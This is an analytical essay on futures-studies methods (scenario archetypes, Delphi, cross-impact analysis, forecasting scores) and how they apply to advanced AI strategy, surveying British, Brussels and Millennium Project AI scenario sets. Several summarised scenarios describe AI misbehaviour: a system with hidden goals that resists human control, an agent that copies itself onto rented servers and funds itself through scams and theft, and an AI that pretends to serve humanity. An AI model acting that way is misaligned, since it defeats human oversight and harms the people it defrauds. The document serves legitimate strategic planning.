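# Scenario archetypes, backcasting and cross-impact analysis as tools for advanced AI strategy

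## What futures studies offers and what AI strategy needs

Futures studies examines possible, probable and preferred futures, usually without claiming to predict one. Its practitioners test plans against scenarios, which describe a possible future or a path to it. Three of its methods bear on advanced AI. Scenario archetypes sort futures into a few generic types, such as continued growth or collapse. Backcasting starts from a preferred future and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. Cross-impact analysis estimates how each event would change the probability of the others. People who work on AI strategy more often use numerical forecasts of when a capability will arrive, or long, dated stories of how events might unfold.

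### From RAND to Hawaii

The organised study of the future dates from the years after the Second World War, when the US Air Force set up the think tank RAND and asked it to think about weapons and enemies decades ahead. The physicist Herman Kahn, one of RAND's early staff, studied nuclear war. As FARSIGHT's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* explains, nobody had fought such a war, so he had to rely on theory instead of experience. According to Rejeski and Olson's *Has Futurism Failed?*, Kahn used scenarios, which were plausible stories, to draw out military planners' assumptions and confront them with what their decisions might lead to. He left RAND in 1961 to found the Hudson Institute.

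His RAND colleague Olaf Helmer preferred to collect judgements. *Our Future History*, from Institute for the Future, describes Helmer's Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then reconsider their own, repeating the process four times. Anonymity keeps senior or forceful people from steering the group. Helmer and another RAND researcher, Ted Gordon, also originated cross-impact analysis. The field therefore had both narrative and quantitative methods from early on, though they have never fully merged.

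Royal Dutch Shell brought scenarios into business. From 1965 the company used a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. In 1967 two of its planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, joined a Hudson Institute exercise, led by Kahn, that looked ahead to the year 2000. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, describes the two worlds the exercise produced, one of free trade and steady growth and the other of protectionism and state control. Shell completed its first formal round of scenarios in November 1971, according to Harvard Business Review (2013), and soon phased out the old system.

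Wack (1985) argued in *Scenarios* that forecasts are often right because the world often doesn't change much. This makes them dangerous, because they fail at the big shifts, when a company needs them most. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent economic forecasters was for the US economy to grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

Universities took up the subject in the same years. Hawaii's legislature established the Hawaii Research Center for Futures Studies in 1971. The political scientist Jim Dator, who sorted images of the future into four types, ran it for decades. The centre encourages people to consider many futures and to discuss them with people who hold competing visions, a different aim from estimating Soviet weapons. Inayatullah (2013), in *Futures Studies*, describes the field as moving from predicting the future to mapping alternatives, and then to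 shaping the futures people want.

In the United States, the movement peaked around 1980. Critics pointed to failed predictions and to forecasts that seemed shaped by their authors' politics, and Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Meanwhile, dozens of other countries launched national foresight exercises. Computing researchers have recently begun using scenarios too. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) identified 59 papers from the past decade that used them to explore emerging technologies. About a third were mainly on AI, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later.

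### Possible, probable and preferred futures

In *The Futures Cone, use and history*, Voros (2017) uses different verbs to distinguish the main kinds of future. A possible future might happen, perhaps through knowledge that nobody has yet. A plausible future could happen given what people now understand about physics and society. A probable future is likely to happen, usually based on current trends. A preferable future should happen, and it becomes the preferred future once a group has settled on it. People make all these judgements in the present, and the judgements change over time. The Apollo Moon landing, for example, was once considered preposterous and moved through most of the other categories before it happened.

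A preferred future need not be probable. A group may want what present trends would bring anyway, or something most people consider absurd, and a forecast is not much help in reaching the latter.

The methods differ because their users need to know different things. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), by Börjeson and colleagues, starts from three such questions: what can happen, what will happen, and how to reach a given target. Archetypes and morphological analysis are for people who want to know what can happen. With archetypes, an analyst takes a few generic futures and works out what each would look like for the subject at hand. In morphological analysis, the analyst lists the possible values of each uncertain factor (who builds the most capable AI, how quickly, under what law) and then removes the inconsistent combinations. Forecasting is for people who want to know what will happen,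 and backcasting is for people who have a target.

Two methods are harder to classify. The original form of cross-impact analysis uses probabilities, but Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, report that Börjeson's group classes it with morphological analysis, as a way of keeping forecasts mutually consistent. The detailed stories common in AI safety, of which *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues is the best known, follow a specific path so closely that readers can take them for predictions.

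### The forecaster's vocabulary

Most AI forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which RAND Europe (2025) defines as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Both its speed and how to measure it are disputed, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) shows in a RAND review that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses clock time, with a fast takeoff lasting minutes to days and a slow one lasting decades to centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and defines a slow takeoff as one in which output doubles over four years before it ever doubles over one. Even that would be far faster than any growth in the historical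 record.

A probabilistic forecast assigns a numerical probability to an event defined precisely enough that someone can later check whether it happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes a question of nearly this kind. It asked what length of software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The benchmark, success rate and date are fixed in advance. The median expert answered 3.4 hours.

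To turn that into a forecast with a score, suppose that someone had put an 80% probability on the figure passing three hours by the deadline. The Brier score adds the squared gaps between forecast and outcome, counting both the "yes" and the "no":

- If the figure passes three hours: (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08
- If it does not: (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 2, and a shrug of 50% always scores 0.5. (Some forecasters count only the "yes" term, which halves all of these numbers.)

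A single score is weak evidence, because a sound 80% forecast still fails one time in five. Calibration shows up over many questions. When a calibrated forecaster gives many events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. But a calibrated forecaster isn't necessarily useful. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated, but their forecasts won't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day.

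### Why AI is a hard case

There is no long record of resolved forecasting questions about AGI. Forecasters usually begin with a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and ask how often or how fast the thing happened there. For AGI, the possible reference classes give very different answers. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own adoption, in which case neither precedent would be a good guide. Kahn also had no precedent for nuclear war, but he could work from the physics of the bomb.

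Differences in how forecasters define their targets add to the disagreement. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, was 2047. For the similar-sounding "full automation of labor", it was 2116, 69 years later. Some of the disagreement between disciplines has a similar source. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because the first is predicting when a capability will arrive and the second is predicting when it will affect employment.

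AI also changes so quickly that a scenario project that takes a year of workshops may well be out of date by the time it finishes. Over 25 days in November and December 2025, xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major new model. The *International AI Safety Report* is annual, but it needed two updates within its first year.

Forecasts about AI can affect what happens, because governments, companies and investors respond to them. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran exercises in which players had to respond to news about AGI on behalf of the US government. Those who thought AGI would reward whoever built it first argued for a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. A confident forecast that AGI is imminent and decisive could therefore help start the race it describes. Forecasts may also come from people with a stake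 in them. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies investing most in AI often make the boldest claims about timing, so their spending is weak independent evidence for those claims. Scenarios, too, can be used to influence people. Shell shared its first scenarios with British and American policymakers as well as its own managers, to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the oil producers' organisation.

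Finally, some outcomes would be permanent. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) includes among the worst of these a superintelligent system at odds with humanity's interests, whose relentless optimisation makes the planet uninhabitable. Forecasters normally improve by learning from their errors, but nobody would survive to learn from this outcome. Even if such an outcome is unlikely, strategists still have to decide what to do about it.

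### What a strategist has to decide

A strategist in a government, an AI company or a foundation has to choose which safeguards, laws and research to prepare, and when to start. The timing is difficult because legislation and safety research can take years, while the evidence that they are needed may come late or stay inside the company making the progress. Starting early also has risks, such as writing rules for a technology that then develops differently.

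Sarma and colleagues suggest tying each kind of action to the evidence that matters for it. Security measures should depend on what AI systems can do, since a dangerous capability can matter before anyone deploys it widely. Help for workers can wait for effects in the labour market. They also suggest agreeing on triggers in advance. For example, if AI systems automate more than half of AI research, planners should revisit any plan that assumes AGI is far off.

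A strategist needs more than a date or a probability to make such a decision. Suppose a disaster has a 20% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 100 units. A safeguard that cuts the chance to 15% is worth up to 5 units, but one that reduces neither the chance nor the loss is worth nothing, however accurate the forecast. The strategist therefore has to know what could go wrong, how likely it is, and how much a particular action would change the risk. Forecasts of AGI's arrival mostly address the second of these.

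One response is to look for actions that depend less on the answer. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and keep its long-term options open. That seems sensible, and it reduces some of the need for accurate forecasts. But it also makes the choice of which disasters to plan for more important, because a strategy can only be robust against the futures that someone thought to include.

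### Four tests of a method

AI strategy needs methods that cover the important possibilities, and a wide range of numbers doesn't guarantee that. Wack reproduces a major oil company's 1978 forecast of world oil demand, which gave a range, but by 1984 actual demand was far outside it. With AI, the missed possibilities may be those in the middle. Avin worries about a habit of attending only to the utopian and dystopian extremes, which leaves the large space between them unmapped.

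Scenarios need to be internally consistent. If governments halt large training runs in a scenario, but the computing power used to train the leading models keeps growing at its usual fourfold or more a year, the scenario needs an explanation or a correction. Vivid writing can hide such contradictions, and an author who has become fond of a plot may not look for them.

A numerical forecast is easy to check against events once its date arrives. A set of four scenarios is harder to prove wrong, because something resembling one of them will probably happen. Accounts of Shell's scenarios, for example, disagree. Rejeski and Olson credit them with leading the company to diversify its oil supplies before the embargo of 1973–74, whereas *Ghost in a Shell* treats much of the success story as myth-making by Wack and his followers. Signposts, observable events named beforehand that would show which scenario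 was coming about, would have made this dispute easier to settle.

A method should also change decisions for the better, and one that does well on coverage and consistency can still fail to do so. Wack recalls an early set of four Shell scenarios that spanned a wide range of futures and were each internally consistent, but top management could do nothing with them. His team then studied what each oil-producing country wanted. They concluded that Iran, whose reserves were due to start falling, would stop expanding production and push for higher prices, which managers could plan around.

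It is hardest to establish that a method changes decisions for the better. In the early 1960s a group of RAND analysts went to work for Robert McNamara at the Pentagon, and their quantitative methods certainly changed decisions. Rejeski and Olson trace the obsession with body counts in the Vietnam War to them. To show that a method improves decisions, someone would have to compare choices made with and without it on the same problem.

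## The four archetypes and how they are used to build scenarios

In *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, Jim Dator (2009) recalls assuming, like many early futurists, that there was one true future and that good data and scientific models would reveal it. But he kept finding statements about the future that contradicted one another and still made sense if he accepted their premises. Some writers expected new technology to turn industrial society into a better, post-industrial one. Others argued just as convincingly that overpopulation, pollution and dwindling resources made the outlook bleak. He came to think that accurate prediction was possible only for narrow subjects over short periods, and he began studying the statements themselves, which he calls images of the future.

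He looked for them in corporate and public plans, politicians' speeches, the implications of laws, science fiction, opinion polls and the final chapters of books on other subjects, where authors often speculate about the future. His students and audiences around the world supplied more. After considering several ways of organising the images, he sorted them into four groups: continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation. A few seemed to overlap, but most fell naturally into one of the four, "and no more". He makes two exceptions. In societies that hardly change, people tend to hold a "flat" image, in which the future is much like the past. Other people think the future is in God's hands and therefore unknowable.

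### What each type assumes

Dator describes continued growth as the official view of every modern government, school system and organisation. In this view, public life exists to build a vibrant economy and keep it growing forever. It is by far the most common of the four archetypes, because almost all official statements about the future rest on it.

People who expect collapse think the economy cannot keep growing in a finite world, or that something else will bring society down, such as invasion, a pandemic, a meteor or a failure of will. The result is either extinction or a lower level of development. Dator insists that collapse is not a worst-case scenario. He argues that many people would welcome an end to the rat race and that every disaster has winners, including the lawyers, doctors and soldiers who make a living from other people's misfortunes. For most of his career, clients did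 not want to think about their own organisation collapsing, and even some futurists who used similar archetypes left collapse out. After the 2008 crash, collapse became almost the new official view for some people.

In the discipline archetype, society turns from growth to survival and fair distribution, and organises life around a set of fundamental values. Some people favour this because they believe growth destroys places and values they care about more than new possessions. Others would happily keep growing but think the planet can't support it. Dator's examples of fundamental values range from Hawaiian *aloha* and Christian charity to Juche, the state ideology of North Korea, so a disciplined society can be gentle or brutal.

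In the transformation archetype, technology changes the nature of life. Dator lists robotics and artificial intelligence as the first drivers, before genetic engineering, nanotechnology and space settlement. Humanity takes on a "posthuman" form on an entirely artificial Earth, and intelligent life spreads into the solar system and beyond.

Dator wants the four archetypes to rest on different beliefs about how the world works and what people owe one another. By that standard, a planner who projects high, medium and low growth rates has described three versions of the same future. Dator also treats the archetypes as equally likely in the long run, which few forecasters would accept.

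### Putting people inside a future

At Dator's centre in Hawaii, the four types are usually one part of a longer process that helps a community or organisation choose a preferred future. It has seven parts:

1. Participants discuss the group's history, going back to its beginning if they can.
2. They air their complaints and satisfactions about the present. People who haven't done so may dismiss talk of the future as a way of avoiding urgent problems.
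3. They consider trends and emerging issues, usually over the next 20 to 50 years.
4. They experience at least one alternative future.
5. They describe a future they would prefer.
6. They decide what to do now, and in what order, to move towards it.
7. They set up a permanent unit to watch for new developments, and agree when or how to begin again.

The process can take half a day or several months. Dator advises organisers not to skip any steps and to include everyone the resulting plan would affect.

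The fourth part needs at least 12 people, so that each future has three or more. They sit in groups of no more than ten. Each group either reads a description of one future or enters a room where actors, sounds and even smells simulate it, without seeing the other three. Participants are told to suspend disbelief and not to argue about whether their future is likely, on the grounds that they didn't choose when they were born either.

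The group then discusses what most people would do all day in this future, which of today's economic and environmental problems would be gone, and what new ones people would worry about. They wait until after this discussion to judge how probable this future is and how close it comes to the one they want. Finally, they list five things to do now to bring about its desirable parts and five to prevent the rest.

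Dator prefers no facilitators, because they tend to take over. One member of each group acts as reporter, and he recommends that everyone else also write down their answers, because reporters leave things out. At the debriefing, the organiser reads each future aloud to the rest of the room, which hasn't heard it before, and the reporter then presents the group's answers. If most groups found a way to live well in their future, the organiser points this out. Dator thinks this result helps to show that best and worst cases don't exist. That conclusion seems too strong. The instructions tell people to respond positively and not to dwell on the negative, so they would probably report coping with almost anything. Dator also puts extinction in the same category as the simpler life, and no group could cope with extinction.

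The most elaborate version took place in August 2006, at the launch of a state sustainability project called Hawaii 2050. Jake Dunagan, Stuart Candy and their helpers turned four large rooms at a convention centre into four versions of Hawaii in 2050. Over 500 citizens arrived without preparation. Each spent 45 minutes in one future, where its "representatives" led them through activities, and then 45 minutes in a completely different one. Scribes recorded their answers to set questions, and the organisers analysed the answers for the next stages of the project.

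### Deriving the future of a subject

A researcher can also use the four types without a workshop, by working out what each type would mean for a subject, given its history and present state. Dator calls this deductive forecasting. He remarks that others might call it backcasting, but it starts from a generic type, which need not be a future anyone wants.

His classes at the International Space University in Strasbourg show how this works. He divided the students at random among five short descriptions of the world:

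- The United States dominates the world by military force, abandons multilateral agreements and restricts rights at home.
- Global corporations are the real rulers, and most people are better off than ever, but there is a gigantic underclass.
- Terrorism, the war on terrorism and environmental damage have caused a long depression, and the rich live in walled cities.
- After a brief dark age, people live in small, self-sufficient communities, which trade only to keep on good terms with their neighbours.
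- Artificially intelligent, genetically engineered beings do almost all the work, and humans stand out for their emotions.

None of the descriptions mentions space travel, so the students had to work out for themselves what would become of it in the world described. The first two descriptions are both versions of continued growth, because Dator allows extra futures when four do not capture the main hopes and fears of the day, as long as all four types are included.

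The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) recommends a more structured version for planning its country programmes. A team chooses six to eight drivers, the forces most likely to shape its subject, and asks how each would behave in each type of future. One driver in UNDP's example is how a country governs itself. In the baseline, UNDP's name for continued growth, government distributes resources fairly. In collapse, it fails to respond as rural migrants overwhelm the cities. In the third type, it strictly controls migration and rations resources, and in transformation, local communities take over. The team then turns these notes into full narratives and checks them against the evidence it has gathered.

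*Four Futures for Occupational Safety and Health* describes a similar project. The team split into four groups, and each group considered the same eight drivers before writing a first draft of 400 to 600 words for one archetype. The team could then follow a single driver across all four futures.

Another popular method, the 2×2 matrix, crosses the extremes of two uncertainties to produce four futures. *Leveraging Strategic Foresight to Advance Worker Safety, Health, and Well-Being* points out that archetypes allow a larger set of drivers. They also make it harder to leave out an unwelcome future, since collapse is one of the four archetypes. But the team knows how each scenario ends in advance and has to make every driver fit that ending. The procedure doesn't check whether eight drivers, each behaving as the archetype requires, could coexist in the same world.

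### Rival schemes

UNDP's four labels match those of Andy Hines and his colleagues at the University of Houston, who adapted Dator's types for projects on particular industries and public services. Hines, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Archetype Scenarios across the Three Horizons*, call the subject of such a project a domain. In the baseline, the domain's current way of doing things continues. In collapse, the domain falls into dysfunction, which may mean no more than a recession. In new equilibrium, the domain faces a challenge and survives through compromise, as when governments bailed out banks in the Great Recession. In transformation, the old system cannot be saved, and a system with new rules replaces it.

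New equilibrium replaces discipline but differs from it. A bank bailout, for example, creates a new equilibrium by rescuing the growth economy, whereas Dator's disciplined society gives up growth for the sake of something else. Hines and colleagues treat discipline as a kind of transformation, driven by values instead of technology. UNDP's example of new equilibrium, in which constraints limit freedom and innovation, is closer to Dator's discipline. Two teams using the label "new equilibrium" could therefore write quite different scenarios.

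Clement Bezold, whom Dator mentored, built desirability into the scheme. His "aspirational futures" include a most likely future, which usually resembles continued growth, a challenging one based on what could go wrong, and one or two visionary ones with alternative paths for reaching them. Dator asks participants to judge whether a future is preferable only after they have spent time in it, whereas people using Bezold's method have to decide this while writing the scenarios.

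The Global Scenario Group, an international team assembled in 1995 by the Tellus Institute and the Stockholm Environment Institute, focused on sustainability. In *Branch Points*, Gallopín, Hammond and colleagues sort world futures into three classes: Conventional Worlds, which continue present patterns; Barbarization, in which society degenerates; and Great Transitions, in which it changes for the better. The group later divided each class into two variants, which correspond only loosely to the other schemes.

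| Dator | Hines and colleagues | Nearest Global Scenario Group variants |
|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | Baseline | Market Forces |
| Collapse | Collapse | Breakdown; Fortress World, an authoritarian order |
| Discipline | New equilibrium | Eco-Communalism (closer to Dator); Policy Reform (closer to Hines) |
| Transformation, by technology | Transformation, of any kind | New Sustainability Paradigm, a change of values |

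The small self-sufficient communities in Dator's space exercise represent discipline. The Global Scenario Group puts very similar communities under Great Transitions, so they count as a transformation. The group's scheme has no type for a world that technology remakes, which would be a serious gap in a study of advanced AI.

*Scenario Archetypes* (Hunt, Lombardi and colleagues, 2012) identified more than 450 scenarios published between 1997 and 2011 and sorted over 160 of them into the scheme's six variants. It concluded that four variants were distinct enough to use with the public: Market Forces, Policy Reform, New Sustainability Paradigm and Fortress World. This is also a set of four, but it includes two conventional worlds and no outright breakdown. Some scenarios went into more than one column. TechnoGarden, for example, appears under both Policy Reform and Fortress World, which seem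 hard to confuse. The 160 scenarios are also not independent of one another. The paper mentions one based directly on the Global Scenario Group's work and another that grew out of an earlier scenario in the sample, so some of the agreement comes from shared origins.

The types can also coexist. In *Which Future Are We Living In?*, Raskin (2022) revisits the scenarios he and the rest of the group published in 2002. He describes the world of 2002 as a mixture of all six variants, with Market Forces dominant almost everywhere. Twenty years later, he finds Market Forces still dominant but weaker, while Policy Reform and the two forms of Barbarization have gained ground. If he is right, it will be hard to find a signpost that shows which future has arrived, because several will be present at once in different proportions.

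### Checking old scenarios against history

Hines and colleagues used a framework called Three Horizons to study whether the archetypes tend to occur in a particular order. The first horizon is the present system, usually over the next three to five years. The second is a period of disruption about ten years out, and the third is the new system that follows. They had noticed in their consulting work that the baseline seemed to fit the first horizon, collapse or new equilibrium the second, and transformation the third.

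To test this, they gathered more than 100 old sets of scenarios from the web, journals, archives and their own files. They matched each scenario to an archetype and rated the fit as high, medium or low. They dropped any set that contained a badly fitting scenario, which left 78. An analyst then judged how each domain had actually developed. For a 2007 set on knowledge work, for example, they decided the domain had moved from a baseline of virtual teams, through a new equilibrium of "socially-centric" work, to a transformation called "Personalized Professions".

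Only 25 of the sets had reached the end of the period they covered. The results were as follows:

| Where the domain had got to | All 78 sets | The 25 that had run their course |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the baseline | 26 (33%) | 3 (12%) |
| Collapse | 22 (28%) | 7 (28%) |
| New equilibrium | 21 (27%) | 9 (36%) |
| Between collapse and new equilibrium | 2 (3%) | 1 (4%) |
| Transformation | 7 (9%) | 5 (20%) |

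Five of the seven transformations came through new equilibrium, one through a mixture of new equilibrium and collapse, and one straight from the baseline. Hines and colleagues had expected collapse to be the usual route, on the common view that big changes need a crisis. They say seven cases are too few to settle the matter.

The support for the wider pattern is weaker than it appears in the table. The method assumes that every domain begins in the baseline and assigns each of the other types to a later horizon, which built in much of the expected order before anyone looked at the history. The people who proposed the pattern also judged the outcomes, and 21 of the sets came from projects that Hines had worked on.

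The paper admits that its judgements are subjective, and its treatment of hotels shows how much this matters. It classifies the lodging industry as having moved from baseline to collapse between 2009 and 2020, yet says elsewhere that the major hotel companies survived the rise of Airbnb and operate much as they did before. The pandemic may explain the classification, but the paper also says that Covid jolted the system without collapsing it.

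They conclude that change is generally slower than people think, and that a domain rarely passes through all three horizons quickly. This conclusion depends partly on their starting point. They count from the first weak signals, which they acknowledge lengthens every journey. Airbnb's, for example, takes thirty years because they start with couch-surfing in the late 1990s. Someone who started counting when a technology began to spread would find much faster change in the same history.

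### Whether four types are enough

Dator's claim that there are four types "and no more" rests on his own sorting. His 2009 essay gives no rules for how he sorted the images and no tally of the results. Fergnani and Song (2020), in *Discovering Six Novel Scenario Archetypes in Science Fiction Films*, complain that the method is widely used although it "has never been rigorously tested". The 78 sets can't provide that test, because Hines and colleagues discarded the sets that fit the types badly, which were more than a fifth of those they found. The discarded sets are a likely place to look for a fifth type.

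Fergnani and Jackson (2019), in *Extracting scenario archetypes*, used text analysis to collect material on the future of work, but they had fixed Dator's four types in advance. The software helped sort material into those types but did not determine how many types there were.

In *The six scenario archetypes framework*, Fergnani and Song analysed 140 science fiction films set in the future without starting from the four archetypes. They used grounded theory, in which researchers build their categories from the material as they go, and arrived at six archetypes: Disarray, Growth & Decay, Inversion, The Powers that Be, Threats & New Hopes, and Wasteworlds.

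In *Beyond archetypes*, Lee (2021) doubts that anyone can discover the range of human imagination this way. *Her*, *Blade Runner* and *Avatar* all fall under Growth & Decay, a label that captures little of what makes each film distinctive. Five of the six types involve catastrophic change, which Lee connects with how often science fiction features threats, disasters and rebels. That seems right, since film-makers need conflict and a sample of films will therefore contain more ruined worlds than a sample of government plans. The study shows that different researchers sorting different material get a different number of types, but it doesn't show that six is correct.

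Lee proposes learning from literary fiction instead. In David Foster Wallace's novel *Infinite Jest*, companies introduce video calling, users find they miss not being seen, and the industry responds with masks and filters before the business fails. Most innovations fail, at least in part. A scenario team that has to choose between growth, collapse, discipline and transformation could easily overlook a technology that seems very promising at first and then disappoints.

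The images of the future that first puzzled Dator came largely from 1970s arguments about growth and the environment, and three of his four archetypes are still answers to the question of whether growth can or should continue. In his reading list, Dator puts the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would overcome scarcity, under continued growth. He puts Paul and Anne Ehrlich, who warned about overpopulation, under discipline, along with an update of the 1972 study *The Limits to Growth*. Dator had also met images that centred on poverty, ethnicity and gender, but none of his archetypes centres on these or on who holds power. In the space exercise, American military domination and rule by global corporations both count as continued growth, although they would be different to live under.

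In his 2013 address *Four images of the future*, Dator repeats that every image of the future fits one of the four categories. He updates their contents, however, arguing that energy, the economy, the environment and government have shifted so much that every scenario must now include them. This answers the criticism that the archetypes do not change, though three of those four subjects were already central to the debate in the 1970s.

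Hines and colleagues answer this better because they removed growth from the definitions. Any system can carry on, break down, adjust or give way to another, and it is hard to think of a fifth possibility. But the four types are then complete almost by definition, so naming one specifies little about any particular future. For example, two analysts could agree that a domain will undergo "transformation" but disagree about everything else.

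The other, practical defence is that the list doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Dator found that most people, when first asked about the future, describe a continuation of the present, and he designed the exercise to dislodge that assumption. The list only has to make people consider futures they wouldn't have considered by themselves, and collapse, which clients often wanted to avoid, probably does. A planner can then divide a type whenever the differences within it affect the decision, as Dator did with continued growth for his space students. Collapse is the obvious candidate, since it covers both a recession, from which a society can recover, and human extinction.

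## Advanced AI in each of the four archetypes

Dator listed artificial intelligence among the drivers of transformation, but advanced AI could lead to any of his four futures. It could keep economies growing, help start a war that ruins them, or alarm governments so much that they restrict it. A strategist who knows that AI will become very capable therefore still doesn't know which future to plan for.

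Three foresight bodies have written sets of AI scenarios without starting from Dator's types. Their scenarios are useful for working out what each type would mean for AI and for seeing which types experts tend to leave out when nobody asks for all four.

### Three sets of AI scenarios

The British set is the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the office wrote so that government departments could plan from the same futures. Its method dates from 2023, when the office chose five important and very uncertain factors. It gave each factor two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. It then used morphological analysis to remove the inconsistent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office made job losses a separate sixth factor, scored each factor from 1 to 5 and rewrote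 the scenarios.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for access means many developers compete and good models are cheap and widely available. A high score for security means AI mostly behaves as intended and defenders contain most misuse. The scale covers only what the office considers plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI much better than today's.

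In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 for lack of computing power and data, and the AI boom ends in a market correction. AI still writes nearly all code. In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable than in Slow Burn, but anyone can download models almost as good as the best, and criminals use them to run cyberattacks lasting weeks. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved and unemployment holds steady. In Transformation Economy, equally capable AI pushes unemployment to recession levels, and two American companies serve nearly the whole market. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task from 2029. The leading system has acquired hidden goals, including resisting human control, and it already runs critical services.

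The highest capability score appears only with the lowest scores for security and cooperation, so a department that relied on this set of scenarios would never consider a take-off that governments handled well. The office gives no probabilities for the scenarios. It also leaves out any action by the British government so that departments can test their own policies.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which the Brussels think tank published in July 2025, consists of dated stories. The centre varied two main things: whether AI speeds up AI research or progress levels off, and whether one actor dominates or several compete. Those choices give only four combinations, but its wider framework includes other factors, and it settled on five stories. The Centre for Future Generations prepared them through desk research and interviews with specialists, borrowing techniques from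 earlier scenario projects. Each story has two endings:

- **Plateau:** AI developers run short of good training data. AI becomes a cheap, ordinary tool (*A bright winter*), or an unexpected advance spreads to a downloadable model and hackers strip out its safeguards (*Decentralised mayhem*).
- **Big AI:** A few American companies dominate. Europe builds a serious competitor (*The agent economy*), or the companies suspend their European services in a fight over regulation (*Silicon blackmail*).
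- **Diplomacy:** An AI agent called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000, mainly from scams and theft, which frightens governments into cooperating. They agree on a licensing treaty (*Licensed utopia*), or the United States and China restrict releases but cannot agree on anything stronger (*Unstable pause*).
- **Arms race:** China invades Taiwan (*Hot war*), or a nuclear standoff leads to an uneasy truce among three blocs (*Multipolar world*).
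- **Take-off:** AI improves itself. It brings material abundance and machine-led government (*The cognitive revolution*), or it only pretends to serve humanity while pursuing other goals (*Loss of control*).

The third set comes from the Millennium Project, an international network of futurists. Its *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* describes a study in three phases. The project first collected the views of 55 AI leaders on 22 questions. It then ran a Delphi survey in which 335 people from 65 countries assessed about 40 possible rules for AGI and five models of global governance. Finally, five authors wrote scenarios of AGI governance up to 2035: the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, Mariana Todorova, David Wood, José Cordeiro and Jerome Glenn, who heads the project.

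The scenarios range "from failure to success". The Millennium Project announced the first drafts in July 2024 (The Millennium Project, 2024) and released the finished report in August 2026 (The Millennium Project, 2026), a long gap for scenarios that extend only to 2035.

### What each type would mean for AI by 2040

Applying Dator's deductive forecasting to AI strategy means working out, for each archetype, who would hold power, what AI would do, which safety work would matter, and what would already have to be true in 2026.

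In continued growth, AI keeps improving but people remain necessary. By 2040 AI agents do most routine office work, while people set their goals, check the results and answer for mistakes. The Government Office for Science thinks the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s after Augmented Growth. That is about 2.9% a year, a strong rate but one with many precedents. AI companies and the owners of chips and data centres are more powerful than today, though governments can still overrule them. The most important safety work is fairly ordinary. Developers test models before release and report incidents, companies defend themselves against AI-assisted hacking, and workers keep enough skill to notice when an AI is wrong.

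The world would be heading towards this future only if legal liability, public unease and shortages of computing power were strong enough to keep people involved, and if AI were still some distance from running AI research by itself. The second condition is doubtful. The office cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the longest software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time. Task length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months.

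Collapse could begin with the war in *Hot war*. Chinese troops land on Taiwan in 2028, automated command systems retaliate within seconds, and the island's leading chip factories explode. Each side attacks the other's data centres, and the United States threatens to treat any further attack on its own as a nuclear first strike. The story stops there, but if the threat failed and a nuclear exchange followed, by 2040 nobody would be able to make advanced chips. Hospitals, banks and power companies would have lost both their AI and the staff who knew how to work without it. Armies and anyone who controlled food and fuel would hold power, and AI would survive as small models on ageing machines.

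Alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, would do little to prevent this war, because the AI systems in it mostly do what their commanders want. Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, maintaining hotlines between rivals and making sure essential services can run by hand would help more. Some of the conditions this war requires already exist. The Centre for Future Generations notes that advanced AI depends on Taiwanese chip factories, Dutch chip-making equipment and American chip designs.

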